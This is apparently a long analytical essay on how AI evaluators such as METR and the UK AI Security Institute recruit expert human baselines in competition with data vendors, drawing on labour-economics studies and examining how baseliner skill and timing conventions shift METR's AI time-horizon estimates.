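Whether an evaluator can hire experts who have stopped taking more hours from a vendor depends on why they stopped. Suppose a vendor pays a physician $250 an hour and would give her as much work as she wanted, but she stops after 10 hours a week. She must value the free time she would lose by working an eleventh hour at $250 or more, so she would turn down an evaluator that pays $100 an hour, even if she values its mission at another $30 an hour.

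Now suppose she stops because the vendor has only 10 hours of work for her. The vendor's rate no longer matters for the eleventh hour, and she joins the evaluator if

e + m ≥ f

where f is the value of the next best thing she could do with the time. If f is $90, even the senior expert from the example accepts the flat rate. Her timesheet would read 10 hours in both cases, so reports of doctors with two jobs don't show how many would take a third.

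Vendors seem to ration work, since Mercor keeps its machine-learning listing open even when it has no matching project. If an engineer has 10 spare hours a week and Mercor fills them for four weeks out of twelve, she has 80 hours left, enough for ten eight-hour baselines.

The evaluator has to be ready when those weeks come. Mercor's projects also start on short notice, so an expert may get a better offer halfway through an evaluation. METR's bonuses give her a reason to finish. An expert six hours into an eight-hour task can still earn $200 in base pay and a $400 success bonus. If she is confident of succeeding, that works out to $300 an hour for the last two hours. An evaluator that pays a flat rate could get a similar effect by adding a bonus for finishing.

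Rationing probably helps evaluators least with rare specialists, because they may be able to fill all their spare hours with vendor work. Independence rules like those of the European Commission's scientific panel can also force an expert to choose between the two jobs when she has time for both, even in weeks when the panel has no work for her.

### Nurses' pay and hospital deaths in England

According to the model, an employer that pays a flat rate will lose good staff when other employers pay more. English hospitals provide some evidence of this and of its effect on the quality of the work.

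The National Health Service pays nurses nearly the same everywhere in England, although pay for other work is much higher in London than in Newcastle. In *Can pay regulation kill?*, Propper and Van Reenen (2010) used this mismatch to study what happens when outside pay rises and a hospital can't match it. They followed hospitals over time and compared local outside pay with death rates among patients admitted as emergencies with heart attacks. Where outside pay was 10% higher, death rates were 7% higher, for example 21.4 deaths per 100 patients instead of 20.

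The study covered 209 hospitals from 1997 to 2006, according to the University of Chicago's press release *Can wage regulation be deadly?* (2010). In an earlier summary of the research, Propper and Van Reenen (2008) put the increase in deaths at 5%, based on six years of data from over 100 hospitals.

Hospitals in areas with high outside pay had more vacancies and higher turnover, and relied more on temporary agency nurses, whom they could pay above the national scale. These nurses often had less experience and didn't know the hospital as well, and hospitals that used more of them had higher death rates. Sicker patients don't seem to explain the result, because people in many of the high-wage areas were generally healthier. Private firms that could adjust their pay didn't show the same pattern. Still, outside pay didn't vary at random, so other factors that changed with it could explain part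 of the increase.

The American limit on experts' pay is much like the nurses' pay scale, because it doesn't rise when vendors pay more. CAISI can get around the limit as the hospitals did, by paying an outside supplier. Given the English evidence, CAISI has good reason to ask whether the supplier's experts are as experienced as those who turned down the federal rate.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to short evaluation contracts. A ward short of nurses tonight has to manage with the staff it has, but an evaluator can often wait a week for the right toxicologist. The 7% figure also combines the effects of having fewer nurses and less experienced ones. An evaluator with fewer experts might run fewer tests, each as reliable as before.

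### Pay and applicants for public jobs in Mexico

Evaluators could raise their rates, but they might worry about attracting people who care only about the money. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) studied this in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, with an experiment in a real recruitment drive. In 2011, Mexico's government was hiring community development agents for 167 of its most marginalised municipalities. It advertised at 106 recruitment sites and randomly set the pay offered at each one. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* reports that 65 sites advertised 5,000 pesos a month and 41 advertised 3,750. Applicants took tests of their intelligence, personality and motivation to serve the public.

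The sites with higher pay attracted applicants who scored higher on the intelligence test, had earned more in other jobs and had more work experience. These applicants were also more motivated to serve the public, so the government didn't have to trade motivation for ability.

Pay had a large effect on numbers as well. A 33% higher salary brought 26% more applications, and it raised the share of selected candidates who filled a post by 35%. The two effects multiply:

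1.26 × 1.35 ≈ 1.70

The government could therefore fill about 70% more posts for a third more pay. Dal Bó and colleagues put the elasticity of labour supply at about 2.15, which means that each 1% increase in pay brings in roughly 2% more workers. Part of the gain came from recruiters finding it easier to get back in touch with candidates when the salary was higher.

Their model is nearly the same as the one above. A candidate accepts if the wage plus her public service motivation is worth at least as much as her outside opportunity. If ability and motivation are unrelated, higher pay attracts able people who wouldn't have come for the mission alone, and average motivation falls. If abler people also tend to be more motivated, but the difference in motivation is smaller than the difference in what they could earn elsewhere, higher pay raises both average ability and average motivation, as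 it did in Mexico.

If the same is true of AI specialists, senior experts have higher mission values than junior ones, so a flat rate drives away fewer of them. But the difference would have to be very large, because the senior expert in the example needs a mission value of $150 an hour, rather than $30, to stay for $100 an hour.

The direction of the Mexican result probably applies to short contracts too. An evaluator that pays more should attract more and better applicants, and has little reason to fear that they will be less committed. METR struggled to recruit developers after it cut their pay, which is consistent with this, although its limits on AI use were probably the main reason.

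The elasticity is less likely to apply to specialist contractors. The Mexican agents took full-time jobs, while a specialist might work for an evaluator for only two days. She could respond more strongly to pay because she has less to give up, or not at all because she has no free days. Most applicants in Mexico also had alternatives that paid far less than a radiologist's do.

The experiment also shows that working conditions affect whether people accept a job. The government randomly assigned eligible candidates to municipalities within a region, and candidates were much less likely to accept posts in distant or violent ones. Higher pay helped fill posts in the worse municipalities. Evaluation work has milder drawbacks, such as waiting for security clearance or doing without AI tools, but removing one might attract as many experts as a raise would.

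### Bankers and their regulators

Financial regulators have a similar problem to AI evaluators because they need many of the same skills as the companies they watch. *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) offers a theory of who takes which job. In the model, workers are either high-skilled or low-skilled, and every regulator gets the same extra benefit from the job, such as a sense of public service.

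In their numerical example, high-skilled workers succeed at a task two-thirds of the time and low-skilled workers one-third of the time, whichever job they do. Banks pay them 200 and 100 on average. Workers value the extra benefit of being a regulator at 50, so a regulatory agency can hire them for 150 and 50. At the agency, a high-skilled worker costs three times as much as a low-skilled one but is only twice as productive. With a budget of 600, the agency could hire four high-skilled workers and expect fewer than three useful reports, or 12 low-skilled workers and expect four, so it hires low-skilled workers first.

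In the earlier example, the evaluator lost its senior expert because it paid everyone the same. The agency in Bond and Glode's model can pay high-skilled workers more, but it gets better value from less-skilled ones. Regulators could therefore be less skilled than bankers even without pay limits or small budgets, and hiring less-skilled regulators wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. If vendors' offers are a fair measure of how much each of the three AI experts can do, the evaluator also gets better value from less-skilled experts. At the lowest rates they would accept, $40 for the junior and $220 for the senior, a dollar spent on the junior expert buys about 54% more work than a dollar spent on the senior.

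This argument fails if the work is too hard for less skilled people. Suppose a low-skilled regulator produces a useful report only one time in six, and pay stays the same. Each useful report then costs 300 from low-skilled regulators and 225 from high-skilled ones, so the agency should hire high-skilled regulators. Judging whether a chatbot's recipe for anthrax would work is probably like this, because ten general biologists might all miss the same error. But for grading routine medical advice, several competent doctors may well be better value than a famous one.

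The argument also works only if the extra benefit is worth about the same to everyone. If it were worth 50 to high-skilled workers and 25 to low-skilled ones, the agency would have to pay them 150 and 75. It would be paying twice as much for twice the output, so it would have no reason to prefer either group. If the extra benefit came from banking instead, the theory predicts that the regulators would be the more skilled group. Similarly, if physicians would rather train a chatbot than test one, the evaluators could be the more skilled group.

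METR's pay doesn't fit the model very well, which predicts that when workers dislike risk, regulators' pay will depend less on performance than bankers' does. But METR's bonuses depended on success and speed, while Mercor mostly pays by the hour.

Bond and Glode also predict that when banks boom, regulators lose their ablest people, leaving fewer and less skilled regulators to watch more bankers, and misbehaviour increases. PBS describes a study which found that American bank regulators leave for Wall Street when the economy is booming, and bankers move to regulatory agencies when times are bad. This supports part of the prediction but doesn't establish that the ablest regulators are the ones who leave. Vendors' revenue is growing so quickly that evaluators may now be in the part of the same cycle when recruiting is hard, and a fall in labs' spending could make experts much easier to recruit.

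Bond and Glode's theory applies better to evaluators' salaried staff than to the physicians and engineers they hire for a few days. Someone on a short contract can also take vendor work, so a boom in that work takes her away from evaluation only if it fills all the hours she is willing to work.

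## Who actually works on independent evaluations

Bond and Glode's theory predicts that banks draw the most skilled people away from their regulators during a boom. If AI labs do the same to independent evaluators, the evaluators should have weaker expert panels than the labs. Readers can partly check this because evaluators usually describe their experts when they publish results. The descriptions cover degrees, employers and years of experience, which are only a rough guide to skill.

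### METR's engineers

METR's time horizons depend mainly on two sets of tasks. HCAST has 97 software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research tasks of about eight hours each. According to Kwa and colleagues, the same pool of outside contractors worked on both. They were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They averaged about five years of experience, and the software engineers had more than the others.

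These people don't seem to be the ones AI labs didn't want. In early 2025, METR asked only for a good sample task, but many of its machine-learning contractors would probably have met Mercor's requirements for human baseliners, such as three years' experience and a top university or employer.

Five years of experience suits HCAST's tasks, because METR expects that someone with a few years' professional experience in the right field could solve most of them. METR wants to know how long a task takes a person who knows the field but has never seen the problem. Timing chief engineers would have measured something else, so METR had little reason to pay for them.

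For the shortest tasks, METR used its own employees instead of contractors. They did 66 tasks that take up to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. METR's usual set-up for contractors adds several seconds or more to each attempt, which is longer than a two-second task itself. Because its own staff did this work, METR didn't have to bid against vendors for people to do it.

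The make-up of this pool is poor evidence about the effects of competition today, because METR recruited much of it before labs were spending heavily through vendors. RE-Bench appeared in 2024 and the time-horizon paper in 2025. At the end of 2024, Mercor's annualized revenue was only about 1% of its October 2026 level.

### OpenAI's professionals

OpenAI's panel for GDPval, a test of how well models do real office work, looks more senior. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) required at least four years' experience in an occupation, and its experts averaged 14. Applicants needed a résumé showing recognition, promotion and management, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, some training and a quiz. Their past employers include Goldman Sachs, Massachusetts General Hospital and the US Department of Justice. OpenAI thanks its "vendor partners", so data vendors may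 have found some of these people.

GDPval's experts averaged 14 years of experience, nearly three times METR's average, but the two panels did different jobs. GDPval covers 44 occupations, many in fields such as law and finance, where long careers are normal. Hardly anyone has 14 years' experience of training large language models, because the technology is too new. OpenAI also asked its experts to supply examples of their own work, which a senior manager can do well. METR asked people to solve an unfamiliar problem under a time limit, and a manager who hasn't written code for five years might be worse at that than someone they supervise.

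OpenAI's advantage may lie more in the number of hours it can buy. To compare models with people, it collected nine expert comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, and it tested seven models this way. That makes

220 × 9 × 7 = 13,860 comparisons

Each comparison took over an hour on average. If experts judged each one separately, grading took about 14,000 hours, more than five times the 2,529 hours of baselining in METR's paper. The true figure is probably lower, because an expert could rank several models' answers in one sitting. Even if every sitting had covered all seven models, grading would have taken around 2,000 hours. That excludes writing and reviewing the tasks, and the 1,320 tasks in the full set received an average of five human reviews each.

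### Debate champions and professional canvassers

The UK AI Security Institute has recruited some highly skilled experts. With the University of Oxford, it tested whether AI is more persuasive than people in text conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). People and AI models tried to change strangers' views on British policies and, in a later experiment, to get them to donate to charity.

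The study's 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions, 11 were continental champions, and they had competed for an average of 8.9 years. The researchers gave them three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and about five practice conversations, and let them vote on which policies to argue for. Of the 56, 43 returned for a second study, which added eight hours of coaching.

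The researchers recruited professional persuaders through a British fundraising firm, which provided 19 canvassers for the experiment on policy views and 18 for the one on donations. A typical canvasser in the first group had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their career. The donation experiment raised money for Save the Children because the firm had already raised more than £800,000 for that charity. An evaluator that hires through a firm doesn't have to recruit each expert separately.

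The debaters earned £30 an hour plus bonuses, far less than the canvassers' £140, so high pay can't have attracted the study's most decorated experts. They may have enjoyed a contest with prizes against an opponent they hadn't met before. But labs probably want champion debaters much less than physicians, and the institute might find it harder to recruit 56 leading virologists on similar terms.

### Researchers from the labs

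It is harder for an evaluator to hire people the labs clearly want, but *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did so on a small scale. The benchmark measures how well a model designs AI experiments and interprets the results. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Each had research experience directly related to the assigned task and spent another four to 16 paid hours reading about the subject before starting.

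A human attempt cost $9,123 on average, including pay at $119 an hour. If all but a few hundred dollars of that was pay, the average attempt took about 75 hours, or nearly two working weeks. The hourly rate was close to the most that Mercor advertises for machine-learning work, so these researchers didn't have to accept much less than a vendor would have paid.

Other evaluators might struggle to repeat this. Jaffe and Sherburn work at P-Zero Research, which appears to be independent of the labs, but both had earlier helped write OpenAI's announcement of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, so they may already have known some of their baseliners. Some of the baseliners who had "recently worked at" a lab may also have been between jobs, with time to spare. The 24 baseliners were enough for eight tasks, but a large benchmark would need more.

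### Authors as judges

For some questions, the best judge is someone who has just spent months on the same problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference. Two of these reviewers, David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris, work at the UK AI Security Institute, and the third, Viet Nguyen, is at the University of Toronto.

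The reviewers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in both scores. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Even so, they were probably better judges than a conference would have supplied. Conferences now receive so many submissions that they often assign papers to reviewers who don't know the subject. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

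The reviewers were also co-authors of the study, so they got academic credit, which a data vendor doesn't normally offer. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took days and needed an expert on that exact question, and such experts were hard to find. The shortage limited the number of tests without lowering the quality of the judges.

| Panel | Run by | Size | Background | How chosen | Source |
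|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST and RE-Bench baseliners | METR | 558 attempts | About 5 years' experience, mostly from top-100 universities | Sample task, at least in early 2025 | Kwa and colleagues |
| Debaters | UK AI Security Institute and Oxford | 56 people | 8.9 years of competition on average | Semi-finalist or better in a major international contest | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Canvassers | UK AI Security Institute and Oxford | 19 and 18 people | About 10,000 career conversations (first group) | Through a fundraising firm | Hackenburg and colleagues |
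| Selected laypeople | UK AI Security Institute and Oxford | 87 people | No professional training required | Four-round persuasion tournament | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| TasteVal baseliners | P-Zero Research | 24 people | Recent work at leading labs and universities | Research experience related to the task | Jaffe and Sherburn |
| Reviewers of AI-written papers | Princeton-led group | 3 people | Months of work on the same question | Authors of the original papers | Kirgis and colleagues |
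| GDPval experts | OpenAI | 44 occupations | 14 years' experience on average | Résumé, interview, background check, training and quiz | Patwardhan and colleagues |

Excluding the laypeople, whom the researchers chose for their results rather than their careers, METR's panel is the only independent one that looks clearly less senior than OpenAI's. The table isn't a fair sample of all evaluations, since researchers who recruit impressive people have more reason to describe them in detail.

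### Credentials and skill

The persuasion study allows a rare comparison of credentials with results, because several kinds of people did nearly the same task. Besides the debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 132 ordinary people from Prolific. They also ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 Prolific workers and invited roughly the top tenth to join the study.

The ordinary recruits shifted opinion by an average of 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 6.9 for the canvassers and 8.3 for the debaters. The tournament's best performers, whom the researchers had chosen without requiring any professional training, averaged 7.2. The margins of error for the last three groups overlap, so nobody can reliably rank them. Someone choosing from résumés would surely have ranked the canvassers well above the tournament's best performers, and would probably have been wrong.

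The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the canvassers, who had no practice on the platform and may be better at talking than typing. But it suggests that a good screening test can find skill that a résumé would miss. METR's sample task works on the same principle. However, the tournament took 9,475 conversations, and a similar one for toxicologists would be much harder to run.

The study also found no measurable difference in persuasiveness between debaters. If the institute had lost a world champion to a lab, it could have replaced her with a losing semi-finalist and probably got the same result. Specialists are unlikely to be this interchangeable in fields where a few people know something everyone else has missed.

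Résumés also don't show how well someone knows a particular problem. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors faults to fix in METR's own software and compared them with the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81, and both did it perfectly. The contractor may have been just as good an engineer but had never seen the code. People also forget some of what they've learned. In recordings of 50 attempts, METR's baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to set up a network connection.

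The subject of a doctorate also matters. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether models can predict the results of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics, and compares them with a separate group of human experts. In that group, 74.4% had doctorates, 17.9% had master's degrees and 7.7% had bachelor's degrees, which fits a group of 39 people, 29 of them with doctorates. The researchers also matched each person's specialty to the questions. This probably improved the baseline more than the number of doctorates did, because a physicist with a doctorate may know little more about cell biology than the average graduate.

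Some evaluations call for ordinary adults rather than experts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, because its aim is to measure general human abilities. Such a panel would be much less expert than OpenAI's by design.

### Whether METR missed the best engineers

In an online discussion of METR's paper, one commenter argued that METR had found its baseliners among friends, professional contacts and strangers on Task Rabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The commenter thought that few of them could reliably do anything that takes much longer than an hour, and that people who can finish a 16-hour task are busy with leading research or making a fortune at Jane Street, a trading firm. The paper, however, describes its baseliners as having top-100 university backgrounds and five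 years' experience.

That description is hard to reconcile with strangers from an odd-jobs site. But the rest of the argument could still be right, because many engineers with a good degree and five years' experience are not among the best. The paper also partly supports the commenter. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the baseliners in the same way as for models, and got only about 1.5 hours. They think this is too low, since METR's bonuses gave people a reason to abandon a hard task early and try an easier one. But they also report that some baseliners lacked the expertise for a task, and that on long tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

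METR checked that every task was possible by having someone complete it, including the tasks that take up to 30 hours. Many of those people were METR's own staff, so this doesn't prove that the contractors could have completed them. The commenter may be right that the pool contained few outstanding engineers, but this is a guess, because there is no public record of whom METR approached or who said no.

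Even if the guess is correct, it is weak evidence about data vendors. An engineer at Jane Street has a demanding full-time job and a very large salary, so METR would find her just as hard to hire for two days if labs had never hired any contractors.

### Virologists and missing details

A shortage of experts would be most worrying in biology, which is also where panels are hardest to compare. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that go wrong. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer describes tests of its own model. The developer used the 107 questions that don't need images.

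"Virology experts" could mean heads of laboratories or people who finished their doctorates last year. The description rules out amateurs, but readers can't tell from it whether the best virologists were working for someone else. A similar problem affects the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, another test in the report. Its human accuracy figure comes from experts who each answered a set of questions chosen for them, so no expert had to know the whole subject.

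Tests like these reduce the number of experts evaluators need. Once virologists have written a set of questions, evaluators can reuse it on every new model until the questions leak or become too easy. An evaluator might therefore need a strong panel for only a few weeks every year or two, which would make high hourly rates easier to afford.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, would make panels easier to compare. It recommends reporting the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them, their scores, the resources they could use and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical.

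Developers' reports don't yet meet this standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 against it. All three included several of the recommended details, but they reported many others inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of them. More recent reports may be better. The persuasion study shows that full reporting is practical, since it gives each group's size, pay, preparation and selection method in a single table.

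### Why a panel might be less senior

These papers don't connect the seniority of a panel to what labs were paying. METR's contractors had less experience than OpenAI's, but they also worked in newer fields, on tasks METR had designed for people with a few years' experience, and partly before vendors became large buyers. Any of these could explain the difference, even if nobody turned METR down for a better offer.

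Two evaluators could publish the same description of their panels, with engineers averaging five years' experience, even if labs' money had hurt only one of them. One might have invited 50 senior engineers, lost them all to vendor work, and settled for junior ones. The other might have wanted junior engineers from the start and hired the first who applied.

An impressive panel can also mislead readers about how hard specialists are to recruit. We don't know whether Jaffe and Sherburn asked 30 researchers or 300 to find their 24. If they asked 300, competition for such people is fierce, and an evaluator with fewer contacts would probably have failed. Reporting how many people refused, and why, would help distinguish these cases and add only a few lines to a methods section.

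## How the skill of human comparison groups changes measured AI ability

If METR lost its best engineers to data vendors and hired slower ones, its results would probably make AI look more capable, and so more alarming, than it is. METR rates a task by how long people take to do it, so if the engineers are slower, a model that completes the same task gets credit for harder work. The size of the error depends on how METR converts people's times into a model's score.

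### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first gives each task a length. If people have completed the task, its length is the geometric mean of their times. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours rather than the five hours an ordinary average would give. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts models' success better than the ordinary average.

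A model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. It fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, p is the model's chance of success, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, log h − log t is zero and p is 50%. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to p = h ÷ (h + t). A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

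Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models released from 2019 to 2025. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated 89 days for models released since 2024.

### If every expert were twice as fast

Suppose stronger experts took half as long on every task. Each t in the formula becomes t ÷ 2, and

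log(h ÷ 2) − log(t ÷ 2) = log h − log t

The model's successes and failures haven't changed, so the curve fits exactly as well as before, but the horizon is half as long. In METR's January 2026 figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would fall from 60 minutes to 30, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 320 to 160. Opus 4.5's horizon would still be 5.3 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Every point on METR's chart would move down by the same distance, so the doubling time would stay the same.

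Halving every time horizon delays a forecast by one doubling time. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, this postpones the arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks by 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long postpones it by 4.8 years. If horizons keep doubling every 89 days, as they have recently, the delay would be about three months. A twofold error matters more to a regulator that requires extra safeguards at a fixed horizon, such as eight hours, because it would impose them on a model whose horizon would be only four hours when measured against top engineers.

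In its January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR accepts that top engineers, such as those at labs, would be faster than its baseliners, but it doesn't estimate by how much. METR also says that different conventions for human times could change the horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. For example, using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would increase average times by about 25%.

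A real change of panel would affect some tasks more than others. METR's own staff timed the shortest tasks, so faster contractors wouldn't change those times. The RE-Bench tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, so better contractors would raise the score a model has to reach. The horizons of recent models would fall much more than GPT-2's, which depends on the shortest tasks. GPT-2's horizon of two seconds is about 11.7 doublings below the 110 minutes of OpenAI's o3. Halving o3's horizon while GPT-2's stayed the same would remove one doubling and lengthen the doubling time only slightly, from 207 days to about 226.

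Other measures can depend far more on the baseliners. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post, defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses people's. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had almost caught up with METR's baseliners, which is why the figure in the title is so absurdly large. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the model's horizon would be 35.9 minutes. The post warns against taking the 444 billion literally and argues for better human baselines.

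### When the error grows with task length

Less skilled engineers might keep up with experts on short tasks but fall behind on long ones, where a bad early decision can waste days. A measurement error that grows with task length can distort the trend in AI time horizons as well as the individual estimates.

Anthropic released the same two Claude models about nine months apart. The rise in measured time horizon from 60 to 320 minutes is 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days. If slow baseliners had doubled only the later model's horizon, because it depends more on long tasks, the true rise would be from 60 to 160 minutes, or one doubling every 193 days. That is close to the 196-day doubling time METR measured over the whole period since 2019. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the example shows how an error in human times could look like faster progress.

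Kwa and colleagues found a likely case of this in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs whose lengths annotators estimated. They timed contractors on six of the repairs. Four estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours. The estimates were too short for easy repairs, which lowered the horizons of older models most. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks, while the newer o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks. Six repairs are a small sample, and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways, so the estimates may explain only part of the gap.

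METR's tasks could have the same problem at the other end of the scale. When METR enlarged its task set, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five. With so few measured times, a consistent error in the lengths of the longer tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025, as METR acknowledged in its January note.

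Overestimating the length of the longest tasks has little effect on the trend measured over a long enough period. METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so overestimating the longest tasks by a factor of two would change the overall doubling time by only about 8%. The claim that progress sped up in 2025 is much less secure because it depends on a few doublings at the top of the range.

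Perfectly accurate human times wouldn't remove every distortion, because tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

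Time spent reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer may explain part of this. In the recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, these activities took up between 25% and 75% of baseliners' time on tasks of five to 15 minutes. A task with long instructions takes a person longer but may be no harder for a model, and hiring better engineers would do little to fix that.

### Random errors in human times

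METR defends its thin baselines with a test in which Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's length by a random factor, based on how much baseliners' times varied, and recalculated the trend 10,000 times. The forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks hardly moved, because lengthening some tasks offset shortening others. The results also largely held when they used only the fastest time for each task, only the slowest, or only the baseliners whose ability they trusted most.

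This defends the long-run trend well, but the newest models' horizons less well. In March 2026, METR estimated that 80% of individual baseliners' times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. With errors that large, many of the tasks listed as longest probably had their lengths overestimated by chance. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than METR's figures for them, which inflates the best models' horizons.

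To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more noise to the data, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggests that leading models' horizons should be about 30% lower, although METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to seven hours and 38 minutes under METR's standard model. The correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5, so METR's defence was reasonable when the paper came out.

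An outside check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reached a similar conclusion about the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if all the human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be 2.3 times too high or too low. ErnestScribbler is a pseudonym, and AI wrote nearly all the code, so someone else needs to check the exact figures.

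METR tried to match people with suitable tasks, so it may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners. If the long tasks went to faster people, their recorded lengths would be too short compared with those of easier tasks, and METR would have underestimated the pace of progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without data on who attempted which tasks, and has asked METR to provide it.

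### Outside contractors and a repository's own maintainers

Kwa and colleagues found the largest difference in speed between people who knew a piece of software and people who didn't. On five real problems from one of METR's code repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. A maintainer solved one problem perfectly in 20 minutes, while a contractor took 113 minutes and the work still needed changes. The range is rough because Kwa and colleagues split one problem in two and report contractors' times for only four of the resulting six.

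A maintainer has context that a contractor lacks, such as where the relevant code is and what caused similar faults before. Lack of skill is a separate problem that would slow someone down even in code they knew. The contractors seem to have had both problems to some extent. They were new to the repository, and some had to ask what bootstrapping was, a common statistical method that a more experienced data analyst would know.

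The comparison can't separate skill from familiarity with the code, because METR didn't time a top engineer who was new to the repository. Suppose such an engineer had taken 40 minutes to make the repair that took a maintainer five and a contractor 81. Skill would then account for a factor of about two and familiarity for a factor of eight. An evaluator could hire this engineer by outbidding a data vendor, but would still have to pay her to learn the code before she could match the maintainer.

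AI models' results on these problems fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. The easiest problem for the maintainers, adding simple comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes. A contractor needed 93 minutes, and the models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts. Unlike the contractors, the models knew the tools and methods, but struggled to work with a large codebase.

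METR makes most of its tasks self-contained so that context matters less, but it thinks its human completion times are probably still too long for professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs. It recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. Read that way, slow times due to missing context aren't really an error, but a reader who pictures an experienced employee will overestimate AI's ability.

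METR's baseliners may also be faster than the average software engineer, which would make tasks look shorter and AI less capable. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the baseliners are a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If so, the direction of the bias isn't obvious, because people in METR's circle could be unusually able or could be less motivated than engineers whose jobs depend on the result.

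### Pay that rises with the reported time

When nobody completes a task under timed conditions, METR relies on a time estimate, and some estimates came from people with a financial incentive to make them long. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task for which METR paid the contributor and his tester more if the tester reported more hours. No baseliner completed the task, so the tester's report was METR's main evidence of how long it takes.

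The contributor says he was honest and that he trusts his tester, and he doesn't accuse anyone else of lying. But he points out that METR's data put the easier version of his task at 18 hours and the harder one at 10. METR's estimates are evidently imprecise, whatever the reason.

Exaggerated hours make a task look longer, so a model that completes it looks more capable. But the trend hardly changed when the contributor recalculated it without the tasks whose times were estimated. He suggests that METR may have corrected the estimates well, or that most of these tasks were so hard that no model completed them.

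If the second explanation is right, the protection won't last. With β at 1, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 9% chance of completing a 10-hour task and a 5% chance of completing an 18-hour one. It will usually fail either way, so the listed length makes little difference. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the chances are 55% and 40%, so the length matters much more. The contributor tested his theory on models from early 2025, whose horizons were less than two hours.

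### Failed and abandoned attempts

Other parts of METR's method have the opposite effect, making tasks look shorter and AI less capable. METR counts only successful attempts, and it stopped most attempts at about eight hours. The bonuses also gave people a reason to abandon hard tasks. The people who would have taken longest therefore tend to be missing from the average.

Suppose four engineers would need 4, 6, 12 and 20 hours to finish the same task. With no time limit, the task's measured length would be 8.7 hours, the geometric mean of their times. If METR stops them at eight hours, only the first two finish, and the measured length falls to 4.9 hours.

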